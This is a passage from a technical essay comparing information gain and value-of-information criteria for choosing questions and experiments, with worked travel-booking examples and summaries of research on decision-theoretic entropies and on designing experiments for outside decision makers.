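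The rule gives no weight to a user's taste in meals when both flights serve the same meal. But it doesn't account for how much is at stake, which matters when a system has two separate choices to make for the user, each between two options, and can ask about only one.

- One is the earlier choice between two ringtones. Settling it gives 1 bit and a value of 0.005.
- In the other, the right option is worth 10 more than the wrong one, and the system is already 90% sure which it is. Settling it gives 0.469 bits and a value of 1.

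The entropy rule asks about the ringtone, although the other question is worth 200 times as much.

The rule can also give a valuable question a score of zero. Asking about the train that might be worth 0.95 had an EVOI of 0.0375, but no user would rank that train first. Learning its value therefore doesn't change the forecast of which option is best, so the question yields 0 bits even though the train could be a safe compromise.

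Hvarfner and colleagues point out that entropy search and its successor need heavy computation. Max-value entropy search needs less, and it measures information about the value of the best option instead of which option is best. That works in optimisation, where each test measures the value of a setting, but it would fail at booking flights. If the meal adds between 0 and 0.6 to the value of either flight, the best flight is worth between 1 and 1.6, depending only on the user's taste in meals. The meals question would yield 2 bits of information about this value, and the time question would yield none. Hvarfner and colleagues' own method combines the two kinds of information and outperformed the earlier entropy methods on a range of optimisation tasks. For the flights, the combination would equal EIG over the whole profile, which is again higher for the meals question.

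### Why no question can hurt on average

For any fixed action, the expected loss is a straight line when plotted against the belief. Decision-theoretic entropy equals the lowest of these lines at each belief, so its graph can bend downwards but never upwards. A function with this shape is *concave*, and its average over several beliefs is never higher than its value at their average. The possible beliefs after an answer average to the current belief, so asking a question never raises the entropy on average.

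A single answer can still raise uncertainty. DeGroot's later paper *Changes in Utility as Information* defines the information in an observation as the change in expected utility and notes that this change may be negative. Suppose travellers answer the time question correctly in 80% of cases.

| Answer | Chance | Belief in "morning" after | Expected regret after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 68% | 0.94 | 0.06 |
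| Evening | 32% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The expected regret before the question was 0.2. An answer of "evening" raises it to 0.5, but the average over both answers is still 0.2, so the question has an EVOI of 0, even though its EIG is 0.18 bits.

DeGroot's 1962 paper also covers the converse, that every suitably regular concave measure of uncertainty is the decision-theoretic entropy of some decision problem if θ has finitely many possible values. Grünwald and Dawid build such a problem from the tangents to the measure's graph. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) concludes that anyone who specifies a measure of uncertainty directly has implicitly chosen a set of decisions that it suits. This weakens the argument that entropy is a neutral choice for a designer who doesn't want to assume any particular decision.

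When θ has infinitely many possible values, as is usual for utility weights, a concave measure of uncertainty can still rise on average after an experiment. Bect and Zhu construct examples. This can't happen with EVOI's measure, or any other built from a decision, because a system that chooses its own action can always ignore an answer and keep its original choice. The risk remains for designers who write down a concave formula without deriving it from a decision.

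Bect and Zhu also examine measures based on the average distance between two random draws from the belief. The agreement scores that Ellis and colleagues used for robots have this form if the agreement function is symmetric. Variance and the chance that two draws have different best options always pass the test for a valid measure. Other distances may fail it, and a system that used one could rate a useful question as harmful.

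### When the two rules must agree

Sometimes one question is better than another for every purpose. David Blackwell gave the condition for this in the early 1950s. Question 1 is at least as informative as question 2 if a system could use the answer to question 1, plus some random numbers, to simulate the answer to question 2 without knowing θ. Statisticians call the simulated answer a *garbling* of the answer to question 1.

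For example, suppose that users answer "Are you an enthusiast?" correctly 80% of the time. If the system reverses one answer in six at random, the result is correct 70% of the time:

$$\tfrac{5}{6}(0.8) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.2) = 0.7$$

So the 80% version is at least as good as the 70% version for any decision, because a system with the better answer can always produce the worse one from it and act on that. Blackwell's theorem, as Iqbal and Rainforth state it, adds the converse for finitely many values of θ and bounded losses. If question 1 leaves no more expected loss than question 2 for every starting belief and every loss, then a system can simulate question 2's answer from question 1's. They also note that the guarantee depends on the system choosing the best action for each new belief.

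EIG and EVOI are both expected reductions in a decision-theoretic entropy, so when one question's answer is a garbling of another's, they rank the two questions the same way, except that one of them may give a tie. For example, the versions with 60% and 55% accuracy both had an EVOI of 0. If EIG and EVOI rank two questions in strictly opposite orders, then neither answer can be a garbling of the other. This was true of every reversal in the earlier sections. A traveller's taste in meals can't be used to simulate their preferred time, and knowing whether a utility is above 0.5 doesn't show whether it is above 0.8.

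A reversal doesn't require an irrelevant parameter. Suppose the system could also ask, "Have you heard of option A?" All enthusiasts and 70% of other users have.

| Question | EIG (bits) | EVOI (utility) |
|---|---|---|
| Are you an enthusiast? (70% correct) | 0.119 | 0.05 |
| Have you heard of A? | 0.169 | 0 |

Both questions concern the same two types of user. Asking whether the user has heard of A yields more information because a "no" proves that the user isn't an enthusiast. But a "no" wouldn't change the recommendation, since the system was already going to recommend B, and a "yes" raises the probability that the user is an enthusiast only from 0.50 to 0.59, just short of the switch point. The less informative question can raise it to 0.70, which is past that point. EIG counts evidence for either type as a gain, but only evidence that the user is an enthusiast can change this decision.

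Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of questions unranked because it ranks one question above another only if that question is at least as good for every belief and every loss. Feldman's *Some Properties of Bayesian Orderings of Experiments* studies a weaker requirement, which fixes the measure of uncertainty and calls one experiment at least as informative as another if it leaves no more uncertainty for every starting belief. Each measure produces its own ordering, which is still partial. A system gets a complete ranking of its questions only when it also fixes the belief, and the question ranked first may depend on which measure it chose.

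### Choosing the loss to fit the task

Researchers can also use the definition to build new rules. In *Generalizing Bayesian Optimization with Decision-theoretic Entropies*, Neiswanger, Yu and colleagues (2022) first used it to recover three established rules in Bayesian optimisation. For each rule, they considered what the system does once testing is over.

| Rule | Final action | Loss |
|---|---|---|
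| Knowledge gradient | Choose any option | Minus the option's value |
| Expected improvement | Choose an option already tested | Minus the option's value |
| Entropy search | Forecast which option is best | Log score |

The knowledge gradient is EVOI for this setting. Expected improvement has the same loss but allows fewer actions, which makes it a different rule. In both, the loss depends only on how good the chosen option is, not on how close it is to the true optimum. Under entropy search, by contrast, a forecaster gains from telling apart two options of almost equal value.

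Neiswanger and colleagues then changed the final action. In one example, the system makes several guesses and its reward depends only on the best one. The second guess should be good in the cases where the first fails, so the ideal pair may not be the two options with the highest expected utility. The travel site would face this task if it could show the user both flights and let them pick. The user would always get the right flight, so the decision-theoretic entropy would be 0 and the value of the time question would fall from 0.2 to 0. The question's EIG would still be 0.722 bits.

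They tested rules designed for three other tasks:

- finding several good options that differ from one another
- sorting locations into bands by the value of some quantity
- finding a series of inputs that produce a given series of outputs

On a test function with many peaks, the rule for finding varied options concentrated its tests on five peaks, while the knowledge gradient spent most of its tests on the highest. The tailored rules did better than random testing, the knowledge gradient, and a rule that tests wherever uncertainty is greatest. However, none of those methods was designed for the tasks, and two of the three tasks measured success by the same loss that the tailored rule was minimising. The experiments show that a rule built for one decision can work badly for another, but they provide less evidence about how the tailored rules would compare with other specialised methods.

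In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to machine learning, where researchers often use entropy to measure a model's uncertainty. They argue that two decision-makers with different losses shouldn't necessarily use the same measure. A forecaster who reports a single number and is judged by squared error should use variance, while one who reports a full distribution and is judged by the log score should use Shannon entropy.

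They also warn against treating a model's EIG about its parameters as the amount by which unlimited data would reduce uncertainty in its predictions, as some researchers do. In simple simulations where the true reduction was known, this estimate was often far off when the model had seen little data. EIG was a better guide to how much the next observation would reveal about the parameters. In an elicitation system, a high EIG score is therefore weak evidence about how much the system's predictions would improve if it kept asking questions.

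Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026) turn the definition into a practical method for choosing training data in *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*. The minimum in the formula makes this difficult, because the system has to find the best action again for every possible answer. They show that the system can skip this search when the loss is a weighted *Bregman divergence*, because the best action then has a simple formula. This large family of losses includes squared error and the log score. The designer can also weight each outcome to make some errors count more.

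Suppose a system predicts film ratings, and its designer multiplies each squared error by the film's true rating because mistakes about films the user would love are more serious. One film's rating is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and another's is equally likely to be 7 or 9. Learning either rating yields 1 bit of information and removes a variance of 1. But under the weighted loss, learning the first rating removes an expected loss of 1.5 and learning the second removes 7.9, so the system should ask about the second film.

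In Huang and colleagues' experiments on regression and classification, matching the data-gathering rule to the loss gave a lower value of that loss on test data than existing rules did. A mismatched rule did worse in a comparison between squared error and a loss that penalises overestimates and underestimates differently. But the shortcut requires that any average of two actions is also an action. Predicted ratings meet this requirement and flights don't, so the shortcut is more useful for predicting what a person thinks of each option than for choosing an option from a list.

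### What the two scores cost to compute

The form of EIG based on the entropy of the answer avoids computing a new belief for every possible answer. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) credits this form to Houlsby and colleagues (2011). The system needs only the probability of each answer for each sampled value of θ. To calculate EVOI, the system needs the same probabilities and must also compare the options after every answer.

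Consider a recommender with 100 candidate yes/no questions, 1,000 sampled users and 10,000 options, each described by 20 features.

| Score | Main work to choose one question |
|---|---|
| EIG | 200,000 answer probabilities |
| EVOI, any form of utility | The same, plus 2 billion multiplications |
| EVOI, utility as a weighted sum | The same, plus 44 million multiplications |

To compute EVOI with a general utility function, the system must average each option's utility over all 1,000 sampled users for each of the 200 possible answers. If utility is a weighted sum, it can average the users' weights first and then evaluate each option once, which reduces the extra work by a factor of about 45. To forecast the best option, the system finds each sampled user's best option once, and can then score every question with little more computation than EIG needs. At 20 multiplications per option, finding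 the best options takes about 200 million multiplications, which is less than EVOI needs with a general utility function but more than it needs with a weighted sum.

EIG loses much of this advantage when people can answer on a continuous scale or in their own words, because the system has to simulate answers instead of summing over all the possible ones. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), the work for each candidate question is then the number of simulated answers multiplied by the number of hypotheses, and the result is noisy, so that system uses a faster approximation. When θ is also continuous, the usual method nests one simulation inside another, which *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* describes as noisy and biased.

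EVOI has the same difficulty and adds a search for the best action inside the simulation. Neiswanger and colleagues reduce the computation by adjusting the question and the action chosen after each simulated answer at the same time. Their method follows the slope of the score, so it needs options that vary continuously and a loss without jumps. It would suit a thermostat that must choose a temperature, but not a site with a fixed list of flights. Another approach trains a single rule that maps answers to actions alongside the rule that chooses the questions. Iqbal and Rainforth report a 2026 proof by Rossa and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, this joint training has the same optimal rule for choosing questions as the full calculation.

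## When the decision is not yet known, or someone else makes it

A system can calculate EVOI only if it knows what decision the answers are for. A travel site that asks new users a few questions when they sign up doesn't yet know whether they will want a flight, a city hotel or a retreat. The usual defence of EIG in this situation is that information should be useful whatever the user wants later. Iqbal and Rainforth note that much of the research on experimental design leaves out the later decision and tries only to reduce uncertainty. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* describes EIG as the most common criterion and typically the best-performing one.

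But Shannon entropy gives some later decisions more weight than others. When the unknown is a yes/no fact, we can calculate each decision's weight exactly.

### The decisions inside Shannon entropy

Suppose the site wants to know whether a user prefers quiet places to lively ones, and let p be the probability that they do. A later decision between two actions, such as booking a quiet or a lively hotel, has a single switch point c. The site should book the quiet hotel if p is above c and the lively one if it is below.

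Scale the losses so that the two possible mistakes add up to 1. Wrongly booking the quiet hotel then has a loss of c, and wrongly booking the lively one has a loss of 1 − c. The smallest expected loss is

$$h_c(p) = \min\{(1-c)\,p,\; c\,(1-p)\}$$

When c is 0.6, the choice is between option A, which only enthusiasts value, and option B, which is worth 0.6 to everyone.

The graph of this function is two straight lines that meet at c. The slope is 1 − c on the left and −c on the right, so it falls by exactly 1 at the switch point and changes nowhere else. Now add up many decisions of this kind, giving a weight of w(c) to those with switch points near c. At any value of p, only the decisions that switch there make the total bend, so the slope of the total falls at the rate w(p). The second derivative measures how fast a slope changes, so for any measure H built this way,

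$$w(p) = -H''(p)$$

For Shannon entropy in nats (the unit with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits),

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p), \qquad H'(p) = \ln\frac{1-p}{p}, \qquad H''(p) = -\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

The weight is therefore 1/(c(1 − c)), and

$$H(p) = \int_0^1 h_c(p)\,\frac{dc}{c(1-c)}$$

Nothing is left over, because both sides are zero when p is 0 or 1.

This is a special case of a theorem that Schervish proved for proper scores in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces earlier versions back to 1966 and loosely compares the result to the way a Fourier transform breaks a signal into simple waves. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the link to the second derivative. Tammet, Järv and Draheim checked the logarithmic case by simulation in *Every pooling rule has its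 world* (2026). They measured how much a forecaster lost by combining two sources in the wrong way, first with the log score and then by adding up the extra losses at every switch point, using the weights above. Both calculations gave 0.0891 bits per forecast.

### What the weights assume

The table shows the weight for several switch points, and the loss from each mistake after multiplying by that weight.

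| Switch point | Weight | Wrongly booking the quiet hotel | Wrongly booking the lively hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 1.01 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1,001 | 1.001 | 1,000 |

The weights are symmetrical, so a switch point of 0.99 counts as much as one of 0.01. Switch points between 0.001 and 0.01 together receive as much weight as those between 0.24 and 0.76. The total weight is infinite because it grows without limit as the range of switch points extends toward 0 or 1.

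Entropy therefore gives great weight to decisions that require near-certainty. That suits a system deciding whether to delete a user's photos or sell their house, since it should be almost sure before it acts. But a site choosing which hotel to show first only needs to know which type the user is more likely to prefer.

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, interprets the weight on a switch point as the probability of facing a decision with that switch point, multiplied by the likely stakes. Equal weight on every switch point gives the Brier score, while weight concentrated near 0.5 gives the spherical score, which is also proper. He finds that the log score fits real decisions only roughly, even when they involve rare events. Someone deciding how much to pay for fire insurance should care whether the chance of a fire is 1% or 0.01%. The difference between one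 in a million and one in ten million has almost no practical effect, but the log score still gives it substantial weight.

Using entropy involves a second assumption when a profile has several parameters. If the parameters are independent, their entropies add up, so using entropy means assuming that every yes/no parameter has the same set of later decisions with the same stakes. Levinstein makes a similar point about beliefs in general. He notes that people are much more likely to act on whether it will rain than on whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand, so he would let the score vary from one belief to another.

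*Modeling the Modeler* (2024) approaches the same issue through the preferences of an analyst who runs experiments to identify a person's utilities. If the analyst ranks experiments by Shannon entropy, the value of narrowing the possibilities to a particular set depends only on how probable that set was beforehand. Ranking by entropy also means preferring experiments whose outcomes are about equally likely. This suits a cautious analyst, because an even split raises the minimum amount the experiment could reveal, but the paper points out that it limits which attitudes to risk the analyst can have.

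Not knowing the later decision is therefore a weak reason to choose entropy. Entropy is useful in such cases because it gives every switch point some weight, so any question that might change the belief gets a positive score. But the Brier score does this too, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* states that there is no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper score to another.

### Averaging over a list of decisions

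A designer who can't name the later decision can often name several plausible ones. The site can calculate each question's EVOI for every decision on the list and average them:

$$\overline{EVOI}(q) = \sum_k \pi_k\,EVOI_k(q)$$

Here π_k is the probability that decision k will come up, and the utilities already reflect how much is at stake. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) describes the same range of possibilities for scoring forecasts. A single spike of weight represents one application, several spikes represent a list, and a smooth curve, such as the one that gives entropy, represents a continuous range.

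The two methods can choose different questions even when there is only one unknown. Suppose the site thinks the user is equally likely to prefer quiet or lively places, and it can ask one of two questions:

- "Do you play music while you work?" Either answer is equally likely, and the probability that the user prefers quiet moves to 0.75 or 0.25.
- "What did you write in your last hotel review?" One time in five the review settles the matter, with either result equally likely. Otherwise it reveals nothing about noise.

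The site lists three decisions and assigns each the same probability. For each decision, the losses from the two possible mistakes again add up to 1.

| Later decision | Switch point | EVOI of music question | EVOI of review question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which hotel to show first | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.050 |
| Whether to book a quiet hotel that costs a little more | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.040 |
| Whether to book a non-refundable week in a silent monastery | 0.95 | 0 | 0.005 |
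| Average | | 0.067 | 0.032 |

The music question is worth about twice as much on average. But its EIG is 0.189 bits, compared with 0.2 bits for the review question, so a site that follows EIG asks about the review. The review question reduces entropy more on average because its answer sometimes leads to certainty, which matters most for decisions like the one about the monastery.

The probabilities come from Levinstein's example about a sports fan. She can find out who is pitching, or take a one-in-five chance of learning the final result. He shows that she should choose the first if she uses the Brier score and the second if she uses the log score.

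### When the list is wrong

The stakes assigned to the decisions on the list can matter as much as the decisions themselves. If mistakes about the monastery were more than 22 times as bad as in the table, the review question would have the higher average, and a designer who underestimated those stakes would choose the wrong question.

Leaving a decision off the list does limited harm if it is unlikely or unimportant. Suppose the list covers 90% of the decisions that will come up, in the right proportions. The question with the highest average value across the list is on average at least as good as any other for those decisions, so it can fall short of the best question overall by at most 10% of the most that any question could gain on the missing ones. That loss is small if the missing decision is which hotel to show first, but it could be large if it is whether to sell a house.

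A list can also give a useful question a score of zero, as it would for the music question if the site had listed only the monastery. One remedy is to add a little weight to every switch point, so that any question that could change the belief has some value. Another is to spread the weight over a limited range. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) does this by raising every forecast below a lower limit to that limit and reducing every forecast above an upper limit to that limit. If no decision switches above 0.9, for example, raising a belief from 0.95 to 0.99 has no value.

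The designer can also give some switch points more weight than others. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a family of curves with two adjustable parameters to score AI agents' forecasts of their own success. Shifting weight towards low switch points puts more emphasis on failed tasks that the agent had expected to complete. This overconfidence can delay handing the task to a person.

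None of these methods helps much if the utilities or the model of how people answer are wrong. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* found that methods aimed at a particular decision can quickly become confident in a choice that a small unmodelled change would overturn. Its own method gathers information about which option has the best worst case across a range of changes that an expert specifies. Its choices were more stable in the paper's experiments, but the protection depends on choosing a suitable range.

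### When a fixed rule acts on the answers

So far, whoever chooses the questions has also chosen the best option given the resulting belief. Iqbal and Rainforth study what happens when someone else acts on the data using a rule the experimenter can't change. For example, a regulator may apply a fixed statistical test to a drug trial, or a trained image classifier may receive new measurements.

They call the experimenter's expected loss under such a rule the *usage risk*, and split it into two parts. For a question q and a rule a,

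$$\text{usage risk}(q, a) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,H_L(P_r) + C(q, a)$$

The first part is the decision-theoretic entropy that remains on average, which is the lowest loss anyone could achieve with the answer. The second part, C, is the *incompatibility cost*, the extra loss the experimenter expects because the rule doesn't always take the best action. C is never negative, and it is zero if the rule always chooses as the experimenter would.

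Standard EVOI minimises only the first part. Iqbal and Rainforth prove that an experimenter who does this loses at most the incompatibility cost of the chosen design, compared with the best possible design. But a poor rule doesn't change which question is best if it adds the same cost to every question.

### How more information can hurt

Suppose a system is 84% sure that a user is an enthusiast. Option A is the better choice whenever that probability is above 60%, but a cautious rule picks A only when the probability is at least 80%. A question has two equally likely answers, one of which would raise the probability to 92% and the other lower it to 76%.

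| | Lowest achievable regret | Incompatibility cost | Usage risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without asking | 0.096 | 0 | 0.096 |
| After asking | 0.096 | 0.080 | 0.176 |

Without the question, the rule picks A. An answer that lowers the probability to 0.76 makes it switch to B, although A is still better by 0.16. The question has an EIG of 0.036 bits and a standard EVOI of 0, but under this rule asking it makes the user worse off by 0.08 on average.

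For problems in which θ has finitely many possible values and the rule depends only on the belief, Iqbal and Rainforth show that more information never hurts on average if and only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function of the belief. In the example, the expected regret climbs to 0.32 as the probability approaches 0.80, then drops suddenly to 0.12. A concave function can't have a drop like that between 0 and 1.

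If the rule fails the condition, no loss can make standard EVOI rank every set of questions correctly. When one question is less informative than another in Blackwell's ordering, EVOI never ranks it higher, whatever the loss, and neither does EIG. But the usage risk sometimes ranks the less informative question higher.

Uncertainty about which rule will apply can restore the guarantee. Suppose the confidence that users require before they accept A is spread evenly between 60% and 100%, and their answers reveal nothing about that level. The expected regret averaged over these users is concave, and the same question reduces it from 0.192 to 0.176, although the question still harms a user who requires exactly 80%.

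As with a list of decisions, an experimenter can average the usage risk over a list of plausible rules or minimise the worst case. Iqbal and Rainforth warn that the worst-case method protects only against rules on the list. They also warn that a design made for one rule can do badly under another, which they saw with two image classifiers. One was trained mostly on precise measurements of the tops of handwritten digits, and the other on the bottoms. Measurements chosen to suit one classifier gave less accurate results with the other.

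### Persuading a sceptical consumer

Their clearest experiment extends a problem that Lindley and Singpurwalla posed in 1991. A manufacturer inspects a batch of goods before a consumer decides whether to accept it. The batch has 16 zones, and a bad batch has a cluster of defects around one of them. The manufacturer can make up to 30 inspections, each of which destroys eight items from one zone and costs 0.004. The manufacturer loses 1 if the consumer accepts a bad batch or rejects a good one.

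The two parties agree on how defects arise but start from different beliefs. The manufacturer thinks 60% of batches are good and has no reason to suspect any particular zone. The consumer thinks only 40% are good, suspects four specific zones, and accepts a batch only if at least 80% sure it is good.

Iqbal and Rainforth trained a policy to anticipate the consumer's rule, and compared it with policies that ignored it.

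| How the manufacturer inspects | Mean loss |
|---|---|
| Anticipates the consumer's rule | 0.265 |
| Aims at the manufacturer's own decision, always 30 inspections | 0.414 |
| Maximises information gain, always 30 inspections | 0.432 |
| At random, always 30 inspections | 0.524 |
| Aims at the manufacturer's own decision, stops when ready | 0.648 |

The policy based on predicting the consumer's decision sent 96% of its first five inspections to the four suspected zones, where evidence would do most to change the consumer's mind. The policy based on the manufacturer's own decision sent 15% there. When the number of inspections wasn't fixed, this second policy made fewer than 15 on 73% of batches, because the manufacturer was already convinced. The consumer then accepted fewer than 1% of them. With no inspections, the consumer would have rejected every batch and the manufacturer's mean loss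 would have been 0.6, so these inspections left the manufacturer worse off.

Some of the winning policy's advantage could have come from stopping early, since 30 inspections add 0.12 to the loss. But even without that 0.12, the best of the other policies would have had a loss of 0.294, so choosing where to inspect, or adapting the number of inspections to the batch, must also have helped.

EIG came close to the best decision-based policy here and did much better than the version that could stop early. But the EIG policy had to use all 30 inspections, so this result doesn't show that entropy suits outside decision makers. The simulated drug trials show that a decision-based method can stop far too early. The sponsor's starting belief already favoured approving the drug, so a design based on the assumption that the regulator would act on that belief included no trial. The regulator's test required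 evidence, so the drug was never approved and the design was worth nothing. Designs that accounted for the test were worth about 58 million euros.

### Choosing among candidates for a cautious decision maker

Another experiment varied the decision maker's caution while keeping the rest of the problem fixed. An experimenter makes 24 noisy measurements of 16 candidates, such as drug compounds. The decision maker then either picks a candidate whose estimated value is more than κ standard deviations above zero or keeps a default worth 0. When κ is 0, this is the best possible rule.

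Iqbal and Rainforth used two versions of the knowledge gradient, which is EVOI for this setting. The standard version was based on the best choice, and the other on the choice the decision maker would make. They were identical when κ was 0, but as caution increased, the loss rose much faster with the standard version. EIG and random measurement did worse still. EIG spread its measurements as evenly as possible, regardless of earlier results, because under this model the fall in entropy depends only on how many times each candidate is measured, and each repeat on the same candidate adds less than the one before.

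With κ = 3, the version that accounted for the rule had a slightly higher best-achievable loss but reduced the incompatibility cost by two thirds. One measurement was rarely enough for a candidate to pass such a cautious rule, so scoring measurements one at a time would have made them look almost worthless. Both versions therefore scored runs of repeated measurements by value per measurement.

The experiment also tested two decision makers using the same data. One was cautious as before, and the other would pick only a candidate with an estimated value above 0.7. Measurements chosen for the average of the two decisions gave better average results than measurements chosen for either one alone. The advantage was largest when the two had few candidates in common, because a policy designed for one ignored candidates that only the other could pick. This supports averaging over a list of decisions,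 at least when the list is correct.

### When the person makes the final choice

Iqbal and Rainforth don't discuss questions about preferences, so applying their results to such questions is an inference. An assistant usually recommends an option and leaves the choice to the user, but standard EVOI assumes that the user will accept whatever the assistant considers best.

Suppose the assistant initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the user is an enthusiast, and the user will accept option A only if the assistant says it is at least 80% sure. A question that people answer correctly 70% of the time has a standard EVOI of 0.05, but it has no value with this user because a "yes" raises the assistant's belief only to 70%. A question that people answer correctly 80% of the time keeps its full value of 0.10.

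Unlike the consumer in the batch inspections, who learns about the goods from them, a user often already knows the answer to a question about their own wishes. The user instead learns the assistant's recommendation and the reasons for it. The assistant would therefore need to predict how the user will respond to those, perhaps by looking at which earlier recommendations they accepted. It might also need to ask about something it already knows. For example, a user who worries about getting to the airport may reject a good flight if the assistant never asked about the journey there.

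Choosing questions for their effect on the user could become manipulative, especially if the assistant earns a commission. Iqbal and Rainforth prove a limited guarantee for decision makers who see all the data, understand how it arises and choose the best action given their own beliefs. By their own estimate, such people can expect to do at least as well as with no data, even if the experimenter has different interests. But the experimenter can still choose which data to collect to suit those interests, and the guarantee fails if the experimenter withholds any of the results. An assistant that shows a user its recommendation but not all the evidence behind it would not meet the conditions.
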